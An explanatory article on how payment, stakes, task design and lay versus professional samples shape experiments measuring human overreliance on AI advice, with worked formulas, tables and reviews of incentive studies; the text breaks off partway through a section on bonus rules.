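# How Pay, Stakes and Choice of Participants Affect Experiments on Overreliance on AI

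## What overreliance experiments measure and who takes part in them

Overreliance on AI means following the advice of an AI system when the advice is wrong. The problem arises wherever software recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which a program has already marked a suspicious spot, a judge sees a computed risk score before deciding on bail, or a loan officer gets a suggestion to approve or refuse a loan. Researchers call such software a decision aid, or just an aid, whether it is a simple formula or modern AI. Hospitals, courts and banks keep a person in charge partly so that someone will catch the aid's mistakes, and experiments on overreliance test how often people do. Psychologists and engineers first asked this question about aircraft cockpits and called the problem automation bias.

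Most participants in today's experiments are students or crowdworkers recruited and paid through online platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They lose a few pence or nothing when they follow bad advice, while a doctor who does the same can harm a patient and end up in court. Readers still apply the results to doctors, pilots, judges and analysts. Whether that is justified depends a good deal on what the experiment measured.

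### One experiment, step by step

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, ran a fairly typical experiment. (XAI is explainable AI, meaning methods that show how a model reached its answer.) Each participant judged ten loan applications, each of which listed eleven facts, such as the applicant's income, the size of the loan and whether the applicant had a credit history. The participant first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy, named the three facts that had counted most, and rated their confidence in the decision. They then saw the AI's answer and either kept their first answer or changed it.

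The researchers trained a working classifier on a public set of loan records to serve as the aid, but they picked the ten cases so that it got seven right and three wrong. Beforehand, they had asked 20 people to judge the applications without the aid, and they got about 60% right. An aid with 70% accuracy could help participants like these, but anyone who always followed it would get three cases wrong.

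The 306 participants worked with five versions of the screen. One showed only the aid's answer, and the other four added explanations through a dashboard of charts, two kinds of scripted chat, or a chat with a large language model. Participants ended up agreeing with the aid on 74% of cases when they saw only its answer and on 85 to 89% when they also saw explanations. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 67%, and the differences were not statistically significant. That makes sense because agreeing with the aid more often helps on the seven cases where it is right but hurts on the three where it is wrong.

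None of the five groups reached 70%, the score a person would get by copying the aid every time. That person would also follow all three wrong recommendations, the worst possible result on overreliance. The number of times participants follow wrong advice therefore means little without the number of times they reject right advice.

### What the researchers count

Underreliance means rejecting the aid's advice when it is right. Studies in which participants answer once before seeing the advice can also measure a switch rate, the share of cases in which participants adopt the aid's answer when it differs from their first one. A study by He and colleagues, who call this the switch fraction, found a rate of 31% when participants saw only the aid's answer and 57 to 58% when they also saw explanations.

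For example, a hypothetical participant, Ana, judges ten cases, and the aid is right on seven. On those seven, her first answer matches the aid's four times and differs three times, and she switches to the aid's answer in two of those three. On the three cases where the aid is wrong, her first answer repeats the aid's mistake once and is right twice, and she switches from one of her two right answers to the aid's wrong one.

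| Measure | Ana's cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | followed 2 of 3 wrong recommendations | 67% |
| Underreliance | rejected 1 of 7 right recommendations | 14% |
| Switch rate | switched in 3 of 5 disagreements | 60% |
| Agreement with the aid | 8 of 10 final answers | 80% |
| Accuracy | 7 of 10 final answers | 70% |

Definitions of overreliance differ on whether to count a mistake the participant had made before seeing the aid's answer, as in one of Ana's two cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines overreliance in its main text as accepting incorrect advice, which gives Ana a rate of 67%. The formula in its appendix counts only correct first answers that the participant changed to incorrect ones because of the advice, and divides by all disagreements, which gives Ana one in five, or 20%.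 Switch rates also depend on the definition. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) defines the switch fraction as a proportion of cases, without limiting it to disagreements, and on a literal reading Ana's rate drops from 60% to 30%. Anyone comparing two published percentages therefore has to check the denominators first.

A group that works without the aid shows how many of the mistakes people would have made anyway. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on decisions in tutoring, included such a group. Its members also made mistakes on the cases the aid got wrong, but significantly less often than participants who had seen the aid's suggestions.

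Some experiments show participants the AI's advice without first asking for their own answer. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, showed 240 people 16 used-car advertisements, each with an AI's verdict on whether the price was reasonable, and asked for one decision per car. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was wrong on four. Participants followed right advice about 72% of the time and wrong advice about 61% of the time. The 11-point gap reflects any ability to tell good advice from bad. This design cannot yield a switch rate, but it avoids a side effect of the two-step version, where having to think about a case before seeing the advice may make people rely on it less.

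In the same experiment, accuracy and overreliance rose together because participants agreed with the AI more often. Those who saw the barest screen followed 56% of the wrong recommendations and got 62% of all cars right. Those who saw the fullest screen, which added explanations and separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical data, followed 65% of the wrong recommendations and got 67% of all cars right. The rise in overreliance is less certain than the rise in accuracy. Each of the four groups had 60 members, who each saw four wrong recommendations, and Mishra and colleagues could not detect a reliable difference between the groups on those cases.

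Following a wrong recommendation is a commission error. Missing a problem because the aid did not report it is an omission error. For example, a writer using a spell-checker may accept a wrong correction, which is a commission error, or overlook a misspelling that the program failed to underline, which is an omission error. The loan and car experiments always displayed a verdict, which left no opportunity for omission errors. They measured only commission errors, so their results do not apply to an alarm that fails to sound.

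### How participants come to a study, and what a mistake costs them

On Prolific, which supplied the participants for both the loan and the car experiment, the researcher sets a base reward that is the same for everyone Prolific sends to the study, however long they take. Prolific requires at least £6 or $8 an hour and recommends £9 or $12. It says that people who finish and provide data should be paid, apart from specified exceptions. According to Prolific's *Who should I reject?*, valid reasons to refuse payment include skipped crucial questions and failed attention checks (questions that tell the reader which option to pick), and the platform removes participants who collect too many rejections. Crowdworkers therefore have a much stronger reason to pass the attention checks than to get the loan task right.

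How much weaker depends on the bonus. He and colleagues paid £4 plus 5 pence for every correct decision. Participants would earn a bonus of 35 pence by copying the aid throughout, 30 pence by working alone at 60% accuracy, and 50 pence by catching all three of the aid's mistakes and getting everything else right. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) paid one of their groups 6 pence for each of 30 distorted photographs that a participant classified correctly. The car experiment paid a flat £2.50 for a median of 17 minutes' work, so wrong answers did not reduce participants' pay. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) found that roughly half of 97 such studies offered both a base payment and a bonus. They point out that participants on these platforms can come to be driven by the money rather than by how serious the decision appears.

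A fixed reward can also unintentionally give the compared groups different hourly pay. Participants in the loan experiment took 22 minutes on average with the bare answer and 62 minutes with the language-model chat. Both groups received £4 in base pay, which comes to almost £11 an hour for the first group and less than £4 an hour for the second.

Researchers usually recruit students through a university's volunteer pool. MIT Sloan's *Participation Status & Compensation* reports that participants typically earn $15 to $25 an hour in the laboratory and $12 to $20 online, and that most researchers pay a flat rate while some pay by performance. Like the crowdworkers in the car experiment, a student paid a flat rate loses no money for a wrong answer.

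Professionals are harder to recruit. Researchers generally have to go through hospitals, employers or professional associations, and an hour of a specialist's time is expensive, so samples tend to be small. Professionals have the training and working habits of the people who will use the aid, but their mistakes in a study do not have the consequences they would have at work. A radiologist who reads archived scans for a study, for example, has no patient waiting and no lawsuit to fear.

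### How common lay samples are

Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for studies published since 2018 and got 729 results. They kept 22 peer-reviewed experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. To be included, a study had to measure behavior and take into account whether the advice was right. Twenty of the 22 used lay people or crowdworkers, and the average sample was 309 people. Eleven acknowledged the limits of using lay participants and tasks far removed from their expertise or stakes. Seven (32%, though the review gives 33%) used a simulated aid, with advice the researchers had made up or scripted to look like a system's output.

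These counts mostly match the review's own list of studies, but its summary slightly overstates the number of exceptions to the use of lay participants. The summary puts two studies under "domain/AI users", but the appendix describes the participants in one of them as "general". That leaves one study, on medical diagnosis, whose participants clearly belong to the field in question. The 22 studies are also not fully independent. Ujwal Gadiraju co-authored five, including the loan experiment, and Krzysztof Gajos co-authored four, so two research groups, each with its own habits of recruitment and pay, account for nine of the studies.

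Raees and Papangelis left out preprints and any study that reported only agreement or switching, so their 22 studies cover only part of the field. They did not require studies to use crowdworkers, though, so researchers chose to use them in 20 of the 22.

The distinction between simulated and actual aids matters less than it seems to, because researchers can control the error rate of either. The loan classifier and the language model that priced the cars were both real, but the researchers chose the examples, which fixed the error rates at 30% and 25%. Participants who use an actual aid may therefore see mistakes at a rate that no deployed system would produce.

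### Level, effect and ranking

Economists have argued for years over whether lay samples and tiny bonuses spoil the results of their own laboratory experiments. The same question applies to experiments on overreliance, and two of the economists' terms are useful for discussing it. An experiment has internal validity if the thing the researchers changed caused the difference they saw. It has external validity if the same cause produces the same effect elsewhere. *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023) quotes a definition of external validity from a 2002 book by William Shadish and colleagues, which covers other experimental units (here, people), settings, treatments and measurements.

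For overreliance, three different results may or may not travel. The reliance level is how often people in a given setting follow the aid, for instance 61% of wrong recommendations. The treatment effect is how much a change in design, such as adding explanations, moves that figure. The ranking is the order of several designs from best to worst. Some invented numbers for the share of wrong advice followed show how they come apart:

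| Design | Crowdworkers | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 60% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Advice with explanation | 50% | 20% | 12% | 35% |
| First answer required | 45% | 15% | 20% | 15% |

Doctors in Hospital A follow bad advice far less often than the crowdworkers do, so the crowdworkers' rate would greatly overstate the hospital's. But explanations lower overreliance by 10 points in both groups, and requiring a first answer lowers it by 15. In Hospital B, both changes help, but explanations help more than requiring a first answer, so a manager who relied on the crowdworkers' ranking would choose the wrong design.

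Explanations reduce overreliance among crowdworkers but increase it among the doctors in Hospital C. This may be because crowdworkers on a flat fee accept the advice without checking it, and an explanation makes some of them pause and notice a mistake. The doctors were already checking each case, and some of them may stop when they read a fluent explanation.

Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, use a framework by the economists Armin Falk and James Heckman to state when experimental results hold in other settings. In this framework, the outcome is Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N). For an overreliance experiment, Y is the share of wrong advice followed, X₁ is the design feature under test, and the remaining X's are everything else that affects Y, such as pay, stakes, skill and time pressure. For the size of an effect to carry over, f must be separable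 in X₁, meaning that the feature works equally strongly whatever the other causes are, and Y must be linear in X₁. For the direction to carry over, Y only has to move the same way as X₁ increases, whatever the other causes are.

The strict condition is especially hard to meet when overreliance is measured as a percentage. A design that reduces overreliance by 10 percentage points among crowdworkers cannot do the same among doctors who already follow only 5% of wrong advice.

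Steven Levitt and John List started much of the debate among economists by naming the stakes and the population among five ways laboratories differ from markets. Kessler and Vesterlund reply that most laboratory studies aim to find only the direction of an effect, and that the two sides hardly disagree about direction. Evidence from other kinds of decisions gives their reply some support. Snowberg and Yariv (2021), in *Testing the Waters*, gave a paid survey of economic behavior to nearly all the undergraduates of one university, a representative sample of Americans and Mechanical Turk workers. Correlations between behaviors were similar in all three samples, though the non-students' answers were noisier. *The Experimenters' Dilemma* (2021) reports a difference in level, with more cooperation online than in the laboratory in a standard game.

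But nobody in those studies had an AI aid, and the reply covers only part of what people want from overreliance research. A designer choosing between two screens only needs to know which one leads to less overreliance, but a hospital may need to know how many of an aid's mistakes its doctors will catch. Snowberg makes the same distinction in the American Economic Association article *Beyond the lab* (2021), using the example of how strongly people discount the future. Students are an adequate sample if a policy depends only on the fact that people discount the future, but the choice of sample matters if the policy depends on the rate.

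Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) note in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* that when an experiment is repeated in several places, there are often fewer sites than site characteristics that could change the effect, so the data cannot show which characteristic is responsible. Researchers therefore need some prior idea of which features of an experiment matter, and pay and effort are good candidates. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos (2022) ran five experiments in which a total of 731 participants looked for the way out of a maze with a simulated AI. The difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected overreliance.

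A designer can settle such features in roughly the following order. The designer first decides how much to pay for a correct answer and by what rule, then sets deadlines and payment per task. Next, the designer chooses ways to detect careless participants and people who secretly consult another AI tool, and then consequences other than money. After that, the designer chooses between students, crowdworkers and professionals, and decides which background traits to measure, such as knowledge of AI. Hospital records and the files of courts and child protection agencies then allow a comparison with aids in actual use. It makes sense to adjust a result to another population or audit a published study only after these steps.

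## Deciding how much to pay for correct answers

Checking an aid's advice takes time and attention, and a participant on a flat fee earns nothing extra for doing it. An accuracy bonus gives participants a reason to check. How strong that reason is depends on the size of the bonus, the effort of checking and how much checking improves the answer. Holstein and colleagues combine these three factors in a simple model that builds on earlier work by Gagan Bansal and others.

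### When accepting the advice pays better

In the model, a participant either accepts the advice or solves the case without it. A correct final answer earns a reward γ, and a wrong one incurs a penalty β. Solving the case also has an effort cost λ, which is the participant's time and attention expressed in money. P_AI is the probability that the advice is correct, and P_H is the probability that the participant would answer correctly without it.

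| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the advice | γ | −β |
| Solve the case | γ − λ | −β − λ |

The effort cost appears twice in the bottom row because a participant who works on a case and still gets it wrong has made the effort anyway. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the average payoff of each choice:

Accept: P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β

Solve: P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ

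Someone who cares only about these payoffs accepts the advice when the upper line is at least as large as the lower one. Collecting terms turns that condition into (P_AI − P_H)(γ + β) ≥ −λ, and dividing by γ + β gives the acceptance formula:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

A participant gains γ + β by being right instead of wrong, since a right answer earns the reward and avoids the penalty. If solving took no effort, the participant would accept the aid's advice only when the aid was more accurate. When solving takes effort, the participant is better off accepting advice even from an aid that is somewhat less accurate than they are.

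Suppose a participant would get 85% of cases right alone, the aid gets 80% right, solving a case takes 2 cents' worth of effort, and there is no penalty for wrong answers. These accuracies are close to those in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos, where pilot participants got 83.5% right alone and the aid got 80% right.

| Reward | Acceptance threshold | Average payoff, accepting | Average payoff, solving | Better choice |
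|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 0.85 − 2/10 = 0.65 | 8 cents | 8.5 − 2 = 6.5 cents | Accept |
| 50 cents | 0.85 − 2/50 = 0.81 | 40 cents | 42.5 − 2 = 40.5 cents | Solve |

The aid's accuracy of 0.80 is above the threshold for the small reward and just below the threshold for the large one. Solving the case and accepting the advice are worth the same when the reward is 40 cents, which is the effort cost of 2 cents divided by the participant's 5-point advantage in accuracy. At 50 cents, solving the case is worth only half a cent more than accepting the advice, which few people would notice. At $2, the difference would be 8 cents.

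The formula depends only on the ratio of effort to pay, so halving the effort has the same effect as doubling the pay. An explanation that makes answers easier to check can therefore partly replace a bonus. In Vasconcelos's experiments, highlighting the aid's suggested path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where the path was hard to check without highlighting, but made no detectable difference in the small and medium ones.

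The probabilities in the formula are for a single case, which matters when the aid is more accurate than the participant on average. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people working alone were right about 60% of the time and the aid 70%. No accuracy bonus, however large, would make it worthwhile to ignore that aid altogether. A bigger bonus would help only participants who could tell from the application or the explanation that a recommendation was probably wrong.

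### Whether following the aid is a bias

Under a flat fee, γ and β are both zero, so the formula divides by zero, but we can still compare the average payoffs, which are 0 for accepting the advice and −λ for solving the case. Accepting has the higher payoff no matter how bad the advice is, and anyone who checks does so for reasons other than money, such as curiosity, pride in being right or feeling that they owe the researcher honest work. Some of Vasconcelos's participants said they enjoyed the mazes.

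Crowdworkers offered a flat fee may still believe that their pay depends on how well they do. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues reported experiments on Mechanical Turk suggesting that workers expected to lose their pay if they did badly enough. That belief gives them some reason to try even without a bonus, though mainly to meet whatever standard they think applies.

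Holstein and colleagues conclude that overreliance can arise even when people are perfectly rational and know exactly how accurate the aid is. The participant with the 10-cent reward follows every wrong recommendation and so has an overreliance rate of 100%, yet has made the best choice given the pay. If a bias is a mistake by the person's own standards, this doesn't seem to be one. A high overreliance rate under a flat fee is therefore weak evidence of automation bias, because sensibly saving effort would produce the same rate as trusting machines too much.

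Varying the pay helps show whether participants follow wrong recommendations to save effort or because they overestimate the aid. If they follow fewer wrong recommendations when a correct answer is worth more, at least some of them were saving effort. If they don't, they may overestimate the aid, they may be unable to do better by trying, or the bonus may still be too small.

A rational decision to skip a check can still do harm, as when a doctor misses a patient's tumor. Professionals also won't necessarily check more than crowdworkers, even though they have more to lose. A doctor who would personally lose $200 from an error and spend $10 worth of time checking has the same ratio of effort to stakes as a crowdworker with a 40-cent reward and a 2-cent effort cost. Holstein and colleagues single out medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation as fields where heavy caseloads keep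 the effort cost high, while pay may not reflect the value of independent judgment.

### One cent against fifty cents

Vasconcelos tested the effect of pay directly in the fourth of the five maze experiments. The 114 participants worked on mazes of 50 by 50 squares, and the aid suggested one of four possible exits. Half of the participants saw only the suggestion, and the other half also saw the suggested path highlighted. Participants earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. At 1 cent, solving a maze is not worthwhile for anyone who values the effort at more than a cent.

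Participants followed wrong suggestions less often when 50 cents was at stake. The estimated difference between the two bonus conditions was 0.93, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the model and the data) from 0.414 to 1.46.

The results table gives no unit for these numbers, but they are probably log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. They cannot be percentage points, because the same kind of analysis in the third experiment produced an interval reaching 153. If they are log-odds, the odds of following a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high at 1 cent as at 50 cents, with an interval from 1.5 to 4.3. People who followed 50% of wrong suggestions at 50 cents would follow about 72% at 1 cent, and people who followed 20% would follow about 39%.

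This is good evidence that pay can affect overreliance, but weak evidence of how large the effect is in a typical study. Hardly any researchers have to choose between bonuses of 1 cent and 50 cents. Every participant also saw both bonuses, which may have made the 1-cent mazes seem unimportant by comparison. Vasconcelos chose this design because people judge amounts of money against a reference point. The difference might well have been smaller between separate groups that each knew only their own bonus.

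The experiment also allows a rough check on whether pay changes the effect of explanations. With bonuses, the highlighted path reduced overreliance by 2.47 on the same scale, compared with a reduction of 1.74 in an earlier experiment with equally large mazes and a flat fee. The intervals overlap, so the bonuses may not have changed the effect.

### When a bonus makes people follow the aid more

Other experiments have found that money makes no difference, or that it changes reliance in a direction the designer might not expect. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach asked crowdworkers to predict the outcomes of speed dates with the help of a machine-learning model. Raising the stakes changed neither how often people revised their predictions to match the model's nor how much they said they trusted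 it.

One reason may be that people who have to predict before they see the advice have already made the effort by the time they decide whether to change their answer. Effort and pay then both drop out of the formula, and people should switch whenever they think the model is more likely to be right, whether a correct answer earns them 1 cent or 50. A bonus could still make them work harder on the first prediction, but extra effort probably doesn't help much in predicting the outcome of a speed date.

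Two older experiments found that incentives could make people rely less on a helpful decision aid. Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen (1986) gave people a useful but imperfect rule for predicting from students' grades which of them had graduated with honors. People with an incentive to be accurate used the rule less. Robert Ashton (1990) found a similar problem when auditors used a decision aid to predict companies' bond ratings. In *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an abstract of an early version of their own experiment, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues interpret both results as unproductive effort, with paid participants trying to work out the answer when they would have done better to rely on the aid.

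The experiment in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2024; published in *Management Science* in 2026) had the opposite result. Almost 1,500 people estimated the nightly price of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna. About two thirds of them got advice from an algorithm after making a first estimate and could then revise their estimate. Some participants earned a fixed amount, some earned more for better estimates, and some competed in a tournament.

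The outcome was the weight of advice, which measures how far people moved from their first estimate toward the algorithm's, from 0% if they ignored it to 100% if they adopted its figure. Among people who got advice from the plain algorithm, pay for individual performance raised the weight by 14 percentage points on the first apartment and by about 9 points on the later ones. Tournament pay raised it by 6 to 7 points on the later apartments. Relying more on the algorithm was generally sensible, because its estimates were far better than the participants' own. Performance pay also led people to spend about six seconds longer on each first estimate but hardly any longer on the final one. Even so, among people who got advice, the incentives did not reliably bring the final estimates closer to the true prices.

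The acceptance formula is consistent with this result if some people like using their own judgment. Their λ is negative, so they accept advice only from an aid that is clearly better than they are. A larger bonus means that acting on this preference costs them more money, which brings them closer to following whichever is more accurate, the aid or themselves. The people in the study by Arkes and colleagues may have reacted in the opposite way because they thought they could beat the rule. On this account, a bonus pushes people toward whatever they *believe* will give the right answer. It reduces overreliance only if they suspect that the advice is wrong or expect to find out by checking.

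The result from Greiner and colleagues suggests that a bonus meant to make participants more skeptical may make them less skeptical when the aid is usually better than they are. The study did not measure overreliance itself, because the algorithm gave price estimates that were more or less close, with no fixed set of wrong recommendations.

### Newer tests with language models

Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 combined accuracy bonuses with advice from language models. None directly replicates the maze experiment, because each also used a different task and kind of aid.

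Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used reasoning puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the third experiment, with 450 people from Prolific, one group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The other group got neither the extra money nor the feedback.

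When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, the group without incentives rejected its answer 20% of the time and the group with incentives rejected it 42% of the time. When the chatbot was right, the incentive group followed it slightly more often, 92% against 88%. So the incentive group was better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. However, Shaw and Nave did not test money and feedback separately, and feedback alone could have taught people that the chatbot made mistakes. The effect of paying 20 cents without giving feedback is therefore unknown from this study.

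Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied only the financial stakes. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, because the language model they used almost always answered these questions incorrectly. Participants could decline to answer. In the groups with stakes, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and declining cost nothing, so γ + β equals 20 cents.

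| Experiment | Advice | Right answers with AI, no stakes | Right answers with AI, stakes | Right answers without AI, no stakes | Right answers without AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, 812 people | on request | 10% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| Study 3, 843 people | on request | 11% | 16% | 28% | 27% |
| Study 4, 853 people | always shown | 7% | 14% | 27% | 27% |

The stakes raised accuracy among people with access to the AI by 5 to 7 percentage points in all three experiments. Where people had to request advice, the stakes also made them ask for it less often. In Study 3, for instance, they asked on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. But people with both the AI and the stakes still did much worse than people with neither. This was an extreme test because the AI was wrong nearly every time, and few real aids are that unreliable.

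Marcoccia and colleagues also asked participants in Study 2 how confident they were, and the answers suggest why the stakes did not have a larger effect. With equal rewards and penalties, answering makes money on average only when the chance of being right is above 50%. People with both the AI and the stakes rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average, so answering must have seemed worthwhile. They got 17% of the questions right, declined 2% and got the rest wrong, losing about 6 cents per question. Doubling the stakes would have little effect on people who are that sure of a wrong answer.

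Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, offered a bonus that sounds much larger and found no reduction in overreliance. Participants checked facts in sentences written by AI, and some had help from a fact-checking model. Those who completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% right earned a bonus equal to their hourly rate. Jain and colleagues measured overreliance as how much worse people with the fact-checking model did than people without it on the cases where the model was wrong.

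By that measure, people who saw the model's evidence, reasoning and verdicts overrelied on it with or without the bonus, and the estimated gap was, if anything, larger with the bonus. The bonus raised the accuracy of people who worked alone from 61% to 67% on the cases where the model was wrong. The groups that had both the aid and the bonus worked a week later than the others, so some of the difference may come from timing. The bonus also required reaching 80% correct, and individual raters averaged around 70% on these difficult sentences, so many of them may have seen little chance of earning it.

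### When extra effort improves the answer

In the formula, effort raises accuracy from P_AI to P_H. If effort doesn't improve accuracy, no bonus makes it worthwhile. Ho and colleagues found that performance pay improved crowdwork only on tasks where working harder leads to better work. Holstein and colleagues connect this to expectancy theory, which says that people make extra effort only if they believe that it will improve their performance and that better performance will be rewarded. A participant who thinks a task is pure guesswork will ignore a generous bonus, even if careful work would earn it.

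The experiments with language models include tasks where effort improves unaided accuracy and tasks where it doesn't. In the study by Shaw and Nave, participants without the chatbot got 42% right with no incentives and 64% right with money and feedback, so trying harder evidently helped. On the film questions, stakes made no difference to unaided accuracy in two of the three experiments, because people can't work out a detail such as the color of a cartoon turtle by concentrating. When the AI was available, the stakes improved accuracy by making people less willing to use bad advice, without making them any better at the questions.

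Much larger sums may not change this. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023), Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered students in Nairobi more than a month's income for correct answers, a hundred times a standard laboratory payment. The tasks did not involve AI and tested for well-known errors of judgment, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate or ignoring how common something is when interpreting new evidence. Students took about 40% longer when the stakes were very high, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all.

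This makes it harder to argue that professionals must be safe from overreliance because they have so much to lose. High stakes should help a good deal if people follow wrong advice mainly to save effort, but may only make them slower if they can't see what is wrong with the advice. In the maze experiment, effort was the main obstacle, since anyone who patiently traces a path can see whether it runs into a wall. Judging whether an applicant will repay a loan is probably closer to the tasks that Enke and colleagues used.

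### Choosing the amount

A designer can test whether a bonus could work by running a small pilot in which nobody sees the aid and half of the participants get the bonus. If both groups are equally accurate, extra effort is probably not improving the answers, and a bonus in the main study will at most change how willing people are to take advice.

The pilot also gives a rough money value for the effort each case takes, based on how long people need and what they usually earn in that time. Vasconcelos measured the value of reduced effort more directly in the fifth experiment. Participants chose between solving a maze without an explanation for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for fewer credits. The software adjusted the lower offer after each choice until they valued the two options about equally. In medium-sized mazes, they were willing to give up about 19 credits more for a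 highlighted path than for a written description of the same path. At 10 cents per 100 credits, the highlighted path, which was easier to use, was worth about 2 cents more per maze.

The smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile is the effort cost of checking divided by the gain in accuracy over simply following the advice. This gain depends on how accurate people are when they see the advice and check it carefully, which may be well above their accuracy when working alone. If an aid is right 80% of the time, checking has an effort cost of 2 cents, and careful checkers reach 95% accuracy, the smallest sufficient bonus is about 13 cents per correct answer. If careful checkers reach only 82%, it is $1.

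These figures are minimums for people who calculate exactly, so the actual bonus should be clearly higher, and participants have to notice it. In Study 2, Marcoccia and colleagues explained the stakes only at the start, and the stakes had no detectable effect on how often people declined to answer. In Study 3, they reminded participants before every question, and people declined more often when money was at stake. They had also stopped asking about confidence, so the reminders may not fully explain the different result.

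If the experiment includes a group without the AI, that group needs the same bonus. In the study by Shaw and Nave, incentives and feedback raised accuracy with a faulty chatbot from 31% to 46%, but they raised accuracy without the chatbot by more. The faulty chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points, up from about 12, although people rejected more of its wrong answers. A researcher who paid only the people with the chatbot would have compared their 46% with the unpaid group's 42% and concluded that bad advice did no harm.

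The most informative design varies the bonus, giving some participants a flat fee and others a bonus well above the minimum. If explanations reduce overreliance in both groups, the result is more likely to hold at other stakes. For 300 people who judge ten cases each and get 85% right, a bonus of 50 cents per correct answer costs $1,275 before platform fees, or about $640 if only half of them receive it. Sample size is a bigger problem than the money, because detecting that an explanation works differently at two levels of pay takes far more participants than detecting that it works at all.

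## Choosing the rule that turns answers into pay

A researcher with about $2 per participant to spend on accuracy could pay 10 cents for each of 20 right answers. The same money could instead fund a bonus for everyone who gets enough answers right, or for people whose answer on one randomly drawn case is right. These rules reward different behavior, and under some of them participants earn the most by copying the AI's answers.

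Researchers rarely explain which rule they chose or why. Kaur and colleagues reviewed 97 studies and found that researchers mentioned a bonus in 52, discussed how incentives may have affected the results in 12, and explained how participants learned about the pay scheme in 5. In 8 studies, the researchers reported nothing about pay.

Suppose an aid is right on 14 of 20 cases, and a participant working alone has a 75% chance of being right on each. The table shows this participant's average bonus under five rules, before subtracting anything for effort.

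| Rule | Copy the aid every time | Work alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents per right answer | $1.40 | $1.50 |
| $2 for getting more than 65% right | $2.00 | $1.57 |
| $2 if one randomly drawn answer is right | $1.40 | $1.50 |
| 10 cents per right answer, minus 10 cents per wrong one | $0.80 | $1.00 |
| 5 cents per right answer, plus 5 cents more if solved alone | $0.70 | $1.50 |

### Pay per right answer and thresholds

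The simplest rule is to pay for each right answer. Vivian Lai, Han Liu and Chenhao Tan (2020) paid 5 cents for every review that a participant labeled correctly. Under this rule, participants earn the same amount for each of the aid's mistakes they catch, regardless of how they do on other cases. But careful work may earn little extra. In the example, it earns an extra 10 cents over the whole session, which may not be enough to justify the effort.

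A threshold can make careful work a losing strategy. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018), who studied predictions of whether defendants would reoffend, paid $1 for finishing and another $5 for an accuracy above 65%. With 20 cases, that means at least 14 right answers. Someone who copies an aid that is right on exactly 14 gets the bonus for certain. Someone who is right 75% of the time alone averages 15 right answers, which is better than the aid, but will sometimes have an unlucky run. The chance of reaching 14 is

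P(X ≥ 14) = Σ C(20, k) · 0.75ᵏ · 0.25²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 20, ≈ 0.79.

About one in five such people would lose the whole bonus by using their own, better judgment. Even a participant with 90% accuracy couldn't improve on a guaranteed bonus, and would also have to do all the work.

This depends on what participants know. If they know only that the aid is right 70% of the time on average, and the number of right answers varies by chance, copying has about a 0.61 probability of reaching the threshold, and working alone gives them a better chance. If the researcher picks cases so that the aid is right on 13, copying never earns the bonus, but with one more right answer it always would.

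A threshold also gives people who expect to miss it no reason to try, as may have happened with the 80% threshold that Jain and colleagues set for their fact-checkers. Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin (2022) paid in proportion to performance above a threshold, which at least gives people who have passed it a reason to keep trying. For numerical estimates, a sliding scale avoids the problem. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) paid 50 cents for forecasts of students' percentile ranks that were within five percentiles of the truth, and 10 cents less for each further five percentiles of error.

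### Paying for one answer drawn at random

Zhuoran Lu and Ming Yin (2021) drew one prediction per participant at random and paid $1 if it was right. Over 20 cases, each right answer is worth 5 cents on average, but participants can think of each case as the one that might earn them a dollar. In theory, because the prize is fixed, both cautious and risk-seeking participants do best by making each answer as likely as possible to be right.

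The rule works only if participants take every case seriously, so the instructions have to explain the draw. In *The Experimenters' Dilemma*, the researchers told participants that each of four decisions was equally likely to count, and told them to treat each one as if it determined their bonus.

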